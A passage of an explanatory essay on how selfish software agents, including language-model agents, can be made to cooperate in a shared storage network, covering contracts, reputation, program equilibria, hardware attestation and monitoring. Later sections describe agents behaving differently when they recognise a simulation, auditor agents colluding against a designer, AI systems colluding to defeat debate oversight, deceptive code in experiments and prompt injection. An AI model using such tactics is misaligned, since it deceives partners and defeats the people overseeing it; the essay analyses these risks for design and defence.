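| **A refuses** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse for A than refusing, and it is better by 2 if B delegates too. The second line of the rule is essential because, if the mediator stored for a lone delegator, B could refuse, collect 3 and leave A with −1. Both agents refusing is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because if either agent refuses, the other gets 0 whether it delegates or not.

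A mediator does not depend on future rounds, so it can work even between agents that will never meet again. But it must be able to carry out the action. If A's owner delegates the decision but keeps control of the disk, the owner can delete B's file afterwards. The mediator would need to hold the disk space itself, or at least control access to it, and both owners would have to trust it with that power. If the mediator fails, everyone who delegated to it is affected.

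In larger groups, tolerating failures also leaves room for free riding. If a mediator contributes to the index for its delegators only when all 100 agents delegate, a single broken machine stops the index. If the mediator requires only 90, the index can survive ten failures, but ten healthy agents can also stay out. With exactly 90 delegating, each delegator earns 1.7, while each outsider earns 2.7 and has no reason to join. The delegators have no reason to leave, because the mediator would stop contributing and their result would fall to 0.

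### A contract with side payments

Under a contract, the agents agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. The payments only move value between the agents, so they cancel out overall. For a pair of storage agents, one clause is enough:

- An agent that refuses to store pays its partner 2.

The contract takes effect only if both agents sign it. The game then looks like this, with A's result first:

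| | B stores | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stores** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Storing is now better by 1 whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would make it dominant. When both agents store, nobody pays anything.

Once the contract is in force, mutual refusal is no longer an equilibrium. However, the agents still have to sign, and A gains nothing by signing if B won't. The whole process therefore still has an equilibrium in which neither agent signs and both refuse to store. Both signatures are required because promises of payment that each player makes on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as Jackson and Wilkie showed in earlier work that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

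The network needs ways to determine whether an agent stored the file and to collect payment from an agent that doesn't want to pay. Value must also be transferable, and an owner who has lost family photographs may not regard 2 units of credit as compensation. An agent that signs contracts too readily may accept lopsided terms and cooperate at a loss.

### Comparing the mechanisms with language models

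In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues used their benchmark, CoopEval, to test whether language models achieve it in practice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

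For repetition and reputation, the researchers set δ to 0.8 and showed the models the last three rounds. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 0.5, so 0.8 was well above the threshold. In the basic form of reputation, a model saw its current partner's recent games. In the extended form, it also saw the records of that partner's past partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a rule, the players voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

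The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually took over the population.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
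| Reputation, basic | 32% | 41% | 17% | not run |
| Reputation, extended | 23% | 36% | 10% | not run |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

When pairs played the prisoner's dilemma, repetition worked almost as well as mediation and contracts. In the public goods game, which resembles the shared index, repetition was much less effective, and only contracts worked well. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a player can't punish one defector in a group without hurting the others, but a contract payment can target the defector alone.

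Selection eliminates the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but under repetition, mediation or contracts it eliminates those that fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". As such models disappear, the rest meet more reliable partners and do even better. Real owners may switch models slowly, so a new network is likely to resemble the first column more than the last.

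Contracts also redistributed the gains. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude's average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

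Mediation and contracts would probably score lower in a real network because, unlike repetition, they relied on enforcement. The experiment's software carried out every mediator's rule and every payment exactly as promised, but the designer of a real network would have to build something that does this.

### Why reputation did badly, and when it works

Reputation worked poorly in CoopEval, and the problems started in the first round. With no history available, the models other than Gemini defected 50–100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many of them began with a bad record. Models then defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Because they had no agreed rule for excusing justified refusals to cooperate, bad reputations could spread. A good record didn't help much either, since models cooperated less with partners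 that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Models did worse with the extended records, even though these should have helped them tell punishment from selfishness. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the extended history from three rounds to two raised the share of the gain from 36% to 54%. A lower δ was also associated with more cooperation under reputation, the opposite of what theory predicts, and Tewolde and colleagues do not explain why.

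Zhu and colleagues got much better results by having agents gossip. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about what the other agent had done, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, six of the eight models they tested never helped anyone. With it, the models helped between 60% and 100% of the time, and five of them at least 94%. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly stopped helping even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Most models also withstood two colluding agents that praised each other and slandered the rest.

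One likely reason for the difference is that gossip includes a judgement as well as a record. An agent reading that B "refused a reliable partner" does not have to work out from a list of moves whether B was in the right. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents what the numbers meant, and even then several models did worse than with gossip. CoopEval's results make it doubtful that the gap comes from the greater weight that Zhu and colleagues' game put on the next round (0.99, compared with a δ of 0.8 in CoopEval). Another difference is that Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, while CoopEval mixed models that may have judged the same conduct differently.

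Other experiments also suggest that reputation affects how models behave. *SODE* (2026) reports that language models cooperate more with partners that have high public scores, and that reasoning models differentiate more by score than other models do. In the experiment of de Melo and colleagues, the recent models cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 42% with partners described as competitive, but the partner's actual conduct had a far larger effect.

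Agents can learn a reputation system from scratch. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten simple agents (not language models) using only the game's own rewards. Each agent learned how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. Cooperation emerged, but it dropped significantly when the agents could not share ratings, and it never started when they could share ratings but not update them from their own experience.

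Some rules emerged that a designer would not choose. In networks where every agent could share ratings with every other, agents tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting with each partner.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, varied how far ratings spread, from no sharing to sharing with the whole population, and found that this affected how much the learning agents cooperated. In a game where agents harvest apples that regrow only if some are left, spreading reputations led to higher rewards and less overharvesting. However, Wu and Silva made each agent's reputation part of its reward, which gave it a direct reason to care about its reputation. A selfish storage agent has a reason to care only if a bad reputation reduces the storage it gets.

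### A rule for choosing

A reasonable rule is to choose the mechanism that requires the least from the network while still making defection unprofitable. Repetition is enough if the same agents can keep meeting and the chance of another round is well above the ratio of cost to benefit. If they can't keep meeting, or if many agents share the benefit, a contract is the best choice, provided that the network can verify conduct and collect payments. A mediator is suitable when payments are impractical but a trusted party can act for the agents. If agents change partners and neither a contract nor a mediator is available, reputation is the fallback.

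This suggests two mechanisms for the storage network. For backups, the designer can assign agents to lasting pairs, announce no end date, and supply default software that starts by storing its partner's data and retaliates in a way that lets the pair recover from mistakes. For the index, an agent gains 0.97 by not contributing, so a contract could charge each non-contributor 1 and divide the money among the other agents. Reputation can still help when an agent loses its partner and needs a new one, but the protocol should specify how agents judge a refusal, because the models judge refusals differently when no rule is given.

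## When agents can read each other's programs

The owner of a software agent can hand over its code before it runs, whereas people can't hand over the reasoning that will produce their next decision, so they rely on promises, track records and threats. Suppose that A and B will meet only once. Instead of choosing an action, each owner submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code, and both then choose whether to store. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner can do better by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term. One of its examples, in which two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, is close to the storage game.

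### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program has a single rule:

- If the partner's program is identical to this one, store. Otherwise, refuse.

If both owners submit this program, the texts match and each agent gets 2. If A's owner submits anything else, B's program does not store and A gets at most 0. Both agents therefore store, even though they will never meet again and have no mediator or contract. Changing A's program also changes what B's program does, whereas A's choice in the original game could not affect B's.

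As in the repeated game, mutual refusal is an equilibrium, and so are some lopsided arrangements. Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for such programs. In the storage game, programs in equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least 0. For example, A's program could store 60% of the time and B's every time, which would give A 2.4 and B 0.8 on average. If B's owner submitted any other program, A's would always refuse.

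This rule is fragile because it requires the programs to be identical. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), the computer scientist Oesterheld imagines one programmer writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other. In the storage network, an update that had reached 50 of the 100 agents would stop about half of all possible pairs from cooperating.

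Loosening the check can leave programs open to exploitation. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the partner's code does, regardless of how it is written. The basic version cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit this program.

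When two copies meet, A stores only if it can prove that B will, and B stores only if it can prove that A will. This seems circular, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves the problem. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. The condition is not trivial, because a consistent system that can handle arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

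Let S be the statement "both programs store". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Each program's search will then find a proof that its partner stores.
2. Both programs will therefore store, which makes S true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the programs' code and basic logic, so the proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The searches succeed and both programs store.

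A real program can't search forever, but Critch showed that the argument still works if each program considers only proofs up to a sufficiently large length. The two programs can have different limits.

The program must look for proof of cooperation, though. A program that stores unless it finds a proof that its partner will refuse sounds more generous, but two copies of it refuse each other. The same four steps show this if S is "both programs refuse". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that it does even worse against the program of Barasz and colleagues, because it cooperates while its partner defects. In the storage game, it would get −1 and its partner 3. They verified the result in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

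Even short programs can be hard to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight, and the outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. The difficulty arises when a program cooperates only because its search for a proof has failed. Its partner then has to prove that the search fails, and that proof may exceed the partner's length limit.

### Simulating the partner

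Instead of looking for a proof, A's program could run B's program and copy the result. But if B's program does the same, each keeps starting the other and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a small amount of unconditional cooperation:

- With probability ε, store without looking at the partner's program.
- Otherwise, run the partner's program against this one and copy what it does.

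Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.05. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain contains 20 runs on average, counting the first. The last run stores, and every run before it copies that choice, so both agents always store. About one chain in 170 goes past 100 runs.

An agent that always refuses gains little from a simulating partner. The partner stores for it only 5% of the time, so the refusing agent averages 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 instead of 2. The partner loses 0.05 on average.

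More generally, suppose that B's program stores with probability p when it faces A's simulating program. A's program then stores with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. B gains 3 when A stores and loses 1 when B itself stores, so B's average result is

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

If ε is below 2/3, then 2 − 3ε is positive, so B does best by always storing (p = 1), which gives it a payoff of 2. If ε is above 2/3, A's program stores unconditionally so often that B does better by refusing.

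Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the unconditional storing as its cooperative first move. The comparison explains the threshold, because the chance of another nested run, 1 − ε, plays the role of the continuation probability δ. An ε below 2/3 corresponds to a δ above 1/3, which is the same threshold as in the repeated storage game. But here the repetition happens inside the computer, before anyone has stored anything.

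Owners don't all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that proof-based and simulating programs cooperate with each other, essentially because a program that copies its partner's behavior acts like a copy of that partner. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies don't cooperate with either kind. The table shows A's average result in the storage game, with ε = 0.05.

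| A's program | B: exact copies only | B: proof-based | B: simulating | B: always stores | B: always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copies only** | 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| **Proof-based** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Simulating** | −0.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |

The shared index is harder because an agent has to consider many partners. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that Oesterheld's program can fail to finish with as few as three players. If the program simulates both other players, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average when ε is 0.05, so new runs start faster than old ones end.

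Their solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it deletes that number and passes the rest of the list to every simulation it starts, so they all stop at the same depth. The owners would have to agree on where the random numbers come from and how to use them. Without a shared list, one agent's simulations may show a defection that another's do not, so the agents can't reliably punish it together.

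### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to say whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

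This accuracy might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose B's program stores whenever it predicts that A will store, and its predictions are correct with probability r. A then averages 3r − 1 by storing and 3(1 − r) by refusing, so storing is better if r is above 2/3. At 88%, A averages 1.64 by storing and 0.36 by refusing. However, the 88% is an average over programs that were not written to fool a language model, and a selfish owner would look for the program that B is most likely to misread.

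Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read their opponent's code. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote new programs after seeing each other's previous ones, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some were allowed to deceive when it helped. The agents allowed to deceive sometimes wrote misleading code, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

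In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon stopped analysing the opponent's code and settled on simple rules similar to tit for tat. In a simulated population where higher-scoring types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. Because the programs played ten rounds, ordinary retaliation could have sustained the cooperation, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading code would be enough for cooperation in a single round.

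Language models can also write the proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in Duclaux and colleagues' project, including proofs of how particular programs play against each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes that language models act as approximate interpreters of each other's code.

### From source code to a running agent

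A language-model agent's behaviour depends largely on billions of numerical weights rather than on a short piece of source code. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem because a program can run a model without interpreting it. But the partner's owner has to provide access to the model, and 20 nested runs of 30 seconds each would take ten minutes.

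The weights are also only part of the agent, so if A simulates B without B's private prompt and memory, it is simulating a different agent. B's owner may not want to reveal a prompt that contains personal details or the worst terms the owner would accept.

Even a complete copy can give misleading results if the agent can tell a simulation from a real encounter. An agent that recognised every simulation could store in all of them, refuse in reality and collect 3. With ε at 0.05, cheating would score higher than honest storing if the agent recognised more than about 65% of simulations and stored only in those. Remarks on artificial settings already appear in some models' output, including GLM 5.3's in Perrault and Wilder's credit experiment, where the model had no particular reason to look for a simulation.

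Duclaux and colleagues prove this more generally. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are those of the original game, so both agents in the storage game would refuse.

A partial solution is to keep the language model out of the final decision. The model can write, as Kimi K2 did, a short conventional program that decides whether to store, and the owner can publish that program. Partners can then read it, test it and perhaps prove that it has certain properties.

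Agents that can read each other's programs still need to know that the program they read is the one that will act. *Proof of Collusion*, a speculative forum post, gives a simple example in which an agent shows its partner a proof-based program, the partner cooperates, and the agent defects. The post suggests that special hardware could help.

### What hardware attestation can certify

Hardware attestation is a way for a processor to certify which software a machine has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor, and the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. If B wants to check A's program, the procedure is roughly this:

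1. A's machine loads the program into a protected area of memory, and the processor computes a hash of the code and its starting data.
2. B sends a new random number, which prevents A from reusing an old certificate.
3. A's processor signs the hash together with the random number.
4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the program it has read.

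The signed message can also include a public key that the loaded program has just created. B can then check that later messages come from the same program.

Attestation makes Tennenholtz's rule much more practical. An agent could store data for any partner whose certified hash is on a list of approved versions, so a software update would only require adding its hash to the list. Owners could keep their code private if partners trusted an auditor to inspect it and approve the hash.

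However, the hash identifies the software without showing that it is safe or cooperative. It covers only what the processor measured, so if the program later downloads a new prompt, the agent may behave differently under the same certificate. For a language-model agent, the measurement would have to include the weights, the prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Partners also have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors.

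In the storage network, the backup also sits on a disk outside the protected memory. A's certified program can accept B's file and write it to the disk, but A's owner can wipe the disk an hour later. Attestation can show B which program made a promise about the backup, but B still needs to check that the file is there. Attestation gives stronger protection when the certified program holds the only key to whatever is at stake, such as an account that pays compensation under a contract.

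### Verification and collusion

Agents that can verify each other's programs can also enforce agreements that go against the designer's interests. Suppose two storage agents audit each other, and each earns a reward for reporting that the other has deleted files. Each may do better by reporting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept quiet. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the designer wants the agents to defect. If they can inspect each other's programs, each can commit to keeping quiet if the other does too.

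Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information this takes, using the same payoffs as the storage game. They gave their eight programs varying amounts of information about which program they were facing, then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. With full information, every population they sampled became fully cooperative.

Partial information about an opponent was often enough for cooperation. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that their opponent was one they would cooperate with. When signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome, but at 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. For programs that required only 50% confidence, the threshold was 14%.

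If real agents behave similarly, a small leak of information could make collusion jump with little warning. Where two language models would fall on this scale is hard to say, and the exact thresholds depend on which programs are chosen. But agents built on the same model may already have a good basis for predicting each other.

*Proof of Collusion* argues that future AI systems with very different goals could use cryptographic proofs to collude, for example when people have them debate each other to expose errors. A reply to the post objects that formally verifying neural networks is likely to remain extremely hard, and that if it became practical, people could use the same methods to make AI systems safer. The objection is weaker for agents that delegate a decision to a short program, since they can verify each other's programs without understanding the models that wrote them.

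The designer of the storage network can limit the risk by controlling who can inspect whom. Storage partners could exchange certified hashes, while the protocol assigns auditors at random and hides their identity from the agents they audit. An auditor and its target would then be unable to check each other's programs before the auditor reports.

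## Which assumptions from human groups hold for machines

Audits, reputations and penalties come from human groups, where they work partly because people have properties that nobody had to design. A villager has one body, remembers last year's quarrels and will still live in the village when a fine is due. Software agents have none of these properties by default, although they can do some things that people can't.

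People recognise each other loosely, by a face, a voice or a mutual friend, so a plausible stranger can talk his way into a group. They make up for this by watching newcomers, gossiping about their behaviour and withdrawing favours. Classical computer networks instead check credentials strictly at admission and then mostly rely on the admitted machines to follow the protocol.

Some designers have applied trust between people directly to their computers. *Friends for Free* (Hales and Arteconi, 2005) describes email filters that treat a message as spam if a friend's computer has classed it as spam. But a reliable friend's computer could still be misconfigured or infected. Likewise, someone could trust the owner of another computer completely and still lose files because of a bug in that computer's program.

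### Computational and behavioural trust

Gligor and Wing (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Trust in Networks of Humans and Computers*, distinguish computational trust, which concerns devices and networks, from behavioural trust, which concerns people and organisations. They imagine a receiver who gets a message over a secure channel and must decide whether to rely on the message. If the receiver can check everything that matters about it for less than it is worth, the receiver does not need to trust the sender. Gligor and Wing call this condition isolation. It also requires protection against a sender who never replies.

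Failing that, the receiver can look for evidence that the sender is trustworthy. If that also takes too many resources, the receiver has to do without the message or go ahead unprotected, which is what they mean by trusting.

When B returns a backup, A can compare the file's hash with the original hash and detect wrong data. A second copy with another agent protects A if B stops responding. But no check that A runs today can show whether B will return the file next month, so A needs evidence about B, or B needs a reason to comply.

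Gligor and Wing treat trustworthiness as a stronger requirement than correctness, because a program can meet its specification and still pass on bad input from a person, restart in the wrong state after a crash, or run with the wrong settings.

An experiment with a version of the trust game illustrates behavioural trust. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. If the investor sends $10 to the trustee, the experimenter quadruples it, so the trustee holds $50 and is supposed to return half. Fourteen of 15 investors sent the money, although the trustee could keep it all. Investors whose trustee cheated could then pay to punish the trustee, who lost $2 for each $1 the investor spent. These investors spent about $11 on average, but only about $2 if a random device had decided that the trustee would cheat.

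People will punish a cheat at their own expense, even when they have nothing to gain. Gligor and Wing attribute this to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being cheated that is separate from the dislike of losing money. They want networks to reduce the fear of betrayal by deterring cheats, which requires holding cheats accountable and punishing them. Selfish agents lack betrayal aversion, so a designer can't count on them to punish cheats unless the protocol gives them an incentive.

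### What people achieve by watching each other

People are poor at spotting lies, so this skill is not what keeps them honest with each other. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Police officers and other professionals did no better than ordinary people when they judged the same statements. Judges who saw video without sound were right only 50.5% of the time, so the lack of a face to read matters little for software agents.

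*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. If so, a fluent lie from a language model may be especially convincing to a person overseeing the model.

Half the statements in a typical experiment are lies, a ratio that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Lies are probably rarer in a working network, which would make accusations less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies and the judges are as accurate as in the experiments. They would flag 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 truths, so only about 12% of their accusations would be right.

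However, these were mostly strangers judging each other on the spot, without aids. In ordinary life people can check the facts, ask around and wait to see what happens. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that groups which successfully share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems do a lot of this checking. According to Ostrom's *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, few long-lived arrangements rely on trust alone. The users usually choose their own monitors. Some groups take turns monitoring, and others pay monitors from a common fund. Monitoring also reassures people who are willing to follow the rules as long as others do.

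In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), Ostrom describes a study of 178 groups of forest users in which more monitoring was associated with denser forest. The denser forest may have led to the monitoring, since a healthy forest is more worth guarding. In laboratory experiments with a shared resource, people who could fine each other but not talk spent so much on fines that they lost much of the benefit. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible result.

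Penalties in lasting groups often start very low. This puzzled Ostrom at first, because breaking the rule was often still profitable after the first fine. She came to see the fine as information for the offender, who learns that others noticed and are still willing to extend trust. A low first penalty suits people who broke a rule by mistake or who want to cooperate if others do.

A small fine does not deter a selfish agent that gains more than the fine by breaking the rule. If refusing to store a backup saves 1 and the first fine is 0.2, the agent still gains 0.8. An agent that can return under a new name may face only the first-offence fine each time. Low initial penalties still make sense for storage agents because many failures will be accidents, but the heavier penalties for repeat failures must apply to the same owner, even if the agent's name changes.

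### Six assumptions about participants

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compares human and AI identity in four respects. A person has a living body, continues through time, has stable features that others can check, such as fingerprints, and has legal standing. An AI agent has only replaceable parts, its working context often resets, it may respond differently to the same input, and the law does not recognise it as a person.

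They conclude that identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles. In the storage network, though, human mechanisms can still work if they apply to the owner, who has a body, a bank account and legal standing.

The table makes this comparison for six assumptions that usually hold in human groups. Here, a "fixed program" means conventional software whose code determines its response to every input.

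| Assumption | Fixed program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each identity has one body | No | No |
| Participants remember the past | Yes, if the program keeps records | Only through saved notes |
| The offender is still there to bear the penalty | Only the owner is | Only the owner is |
| Participants behave differently from each other | Not if they run the same code | Less than their varied wording suggests |
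| Observation is costly | Cheap for messages, harder for disks | Cheap to record, costly to interpret |
| Lying is costly | No | Not reliably |

A person has only one body, but an owner can run hundreds of copies of an AI agent under one credential and use them to inflate votes or ratings, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. This requires only more computing power, whereas a human conspirator would have to recruit accomplices. Even honest owners may lose track of which agent did what when agents share keys, as they did at 45.6% of organisations in a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

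**Lasting memory.** A language-model agent starts each run with no record of its past except what is in its prompt and saved notes. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with human identity, which rests on several kinds of memory, so a person who forgets events may keep skills and emotional ties. An agent that loses its notes has no record of any past partner, and anyone who can edit the notes can erase a defection. But retaliation needs little memory. Tit for tat requires one bit per partner, or 99 bits for a storage agent that deals with all the others, and ordinary software can store those bits outside the language model.

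Punishment in human groups assumes that the offender will have to live with the consequences. Expulsion from a village, for example, can harm a person for years. But shutting down an agent does its owner almost no harm if the owner can restart it from a copy saved before the offence. A penalty therefore has to take something that restarting can't restore, such as the owner's money or access to storage.

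**Varied behaviour.** Human guards differ, so a story that fools one may not fool the next, but an input that breaks a fixed program breaks every copy. Language-model agents are less varied than they look. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next token, some began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City".

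These differences in wording do not make the copies independent judges. Suppose an auditor misses a particular deception 20% of the time. Three auditors with independent errors would all miss it 0.8% of the time, but three copies that always erred together would all miss it 20% of the time.

**Monitoring takes effort.** Watching others takes up people's time, so some of the groups Ostrom studied rotate the duty or pay someone to do it. Computers can record every message using almost no resources. The record is easy to interpret if a fixed program can send only a few kinds of message, and harder if agents explain themselves in prose. In both cases, the record omits actions that involve no message, such as an owner wiping a disk.

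**Lying has consequences.** Bond and DePaulo argue that everyday lies cause liars little anxiety or guilt. The larger risk is that other people will find out and judge them harshly. In one study they cite, students rated being a liar as the least desirable of 555 personality traits. A program can misreport whether its disk is full as easily as it can report the truth, and its owner may be able to replace a discredited identity. Some language models might refuse to lie, but an owner who wants lies can choose another model.

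Designs can fail if they assume that selfish agents report truthfully. Hales and Arteconi simulated a network in which each computer periodically compared its results with those of a random other computer. If the other computer was doing at least as well, the first dropped most of its own connections and copied the other's connections and behaviour. The population became highly cooperative without a central authority, even though each computer was trying to improve its own results. But the simulated computers reported their results and behaviour truthfully, whereas a selfish agent could report whatever brought it more partners.

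### Logs, replay and proof

Unlike human memory, computers can keep records that are hard to alter later. If each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, changing an entry breaks the chain, and anyone who saved a later hash can detect it. But the log's owner can still write a false entry or leave something out. Storage partners can reduce this problem by signing their messages and keeping copies, so that gaps in B's log can be found by checking A's.

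An auditor can also rerun a fixed program on its recorded inputs and compare the results, which is impossible with a person's decision. Language models are harder to replay, but much of their unpredictability is avoidable. Thinking Machines traced the 80 different answers to servers processing several requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the software took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that answers can still vary with the number of processors sharing a model.

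An auditor can check a model without a perfect match. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) reran models with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, and more than 98% of tokens matched. After 300 tokens, their method could distinguish a model from a cheaper, lower-precision version almost perfectly. But the auditor needs the model's weights and the full prompt, so the owner has to reveal the prompt to someone.

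A cryptographic proof of computation lets a checker confirm that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, without running the model again. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with about 32 billion parameters, which works out to roughly 15 to 24 seconds for a 1,000-token reply. This is 40 to 64 times faster than an earlier system, zkLLM, partly because of better hardware, but unlike zkLLM, Sable does not hide the model's weights. At this speed, an agent could prove an occasional important decision, but proving every message in a long negotiation would cause delays.

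### Can proof replace watching?

One argument for relying on proofs and credentials is that a receiver who can verify a message on its own does not need to judge the sender. A valid proof is equally convincing from a friend or a known cheat. Human monitors can be lazy, biased or corrupt, and they judge honesty barely better than chance. Automated auditors may collude with the agents they audit. As proofs come to require less computation, a network could check more of what its agents do without monitors.

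An agent can pass all these checks and still do harm, which is the case for watching it. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current methods authenticate an agent's "container", such as its key or certificate, but not what the agent is about to do. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The agent may then work for the attacker while its signatures remain valid and its model's hash still matches. A proof of computation would also be valid, because the model did produce that output from that input.

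An honest agent can also become dishonest after admission if its owner rewrites the prompt. Agents can also deceive without making a false statement that a partner could check, for example by recommending a storage partner without mentioning its recent failures.

Ostrom cites a comparison of 163 forests in which the 76 that governments had legally protected were no denser than the rest. Drawing a boundary on a map did not make people respect it. Similarly, a credential shows which agents are entitled to take part but doesn't show how they will behave.

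Proof works when the designer can say exactly, and in advance, what counts as cooperation. "Return the file with this hash" meets that standard, while "refuse only for a good reason" does not. This suggests dividing the actions in a network according to the evidence available:

| Evidence available | Examples in the storage network | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can prove the action | Signing a promise, returning the right file | Check every time and reject failures automatically |
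| Others can only observe it | Keeping a file from month to month, answering promptly | Check at random, keep records and penalise failures |
| Others can only judge it | Giving an honest excuse, recommending a partner fairly | Use independent judges, start with small penalties and allow appeals |

A single action can involve more than one kind of evidence. B can prove that it has A's file at the time of a check, but proving that it continues to store the file requires repeated checks.

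Judgement is the least reliable basis for a penalty, so the designer should look for rules that require less judgement. If agents often blame full disks, the protocol can require each agent to reserve space when it joins, and partners can test that it is there. If agents go silent and blame power cuts, the protocol can treat any failure to answer within a day as a refusal, whatever the reason.

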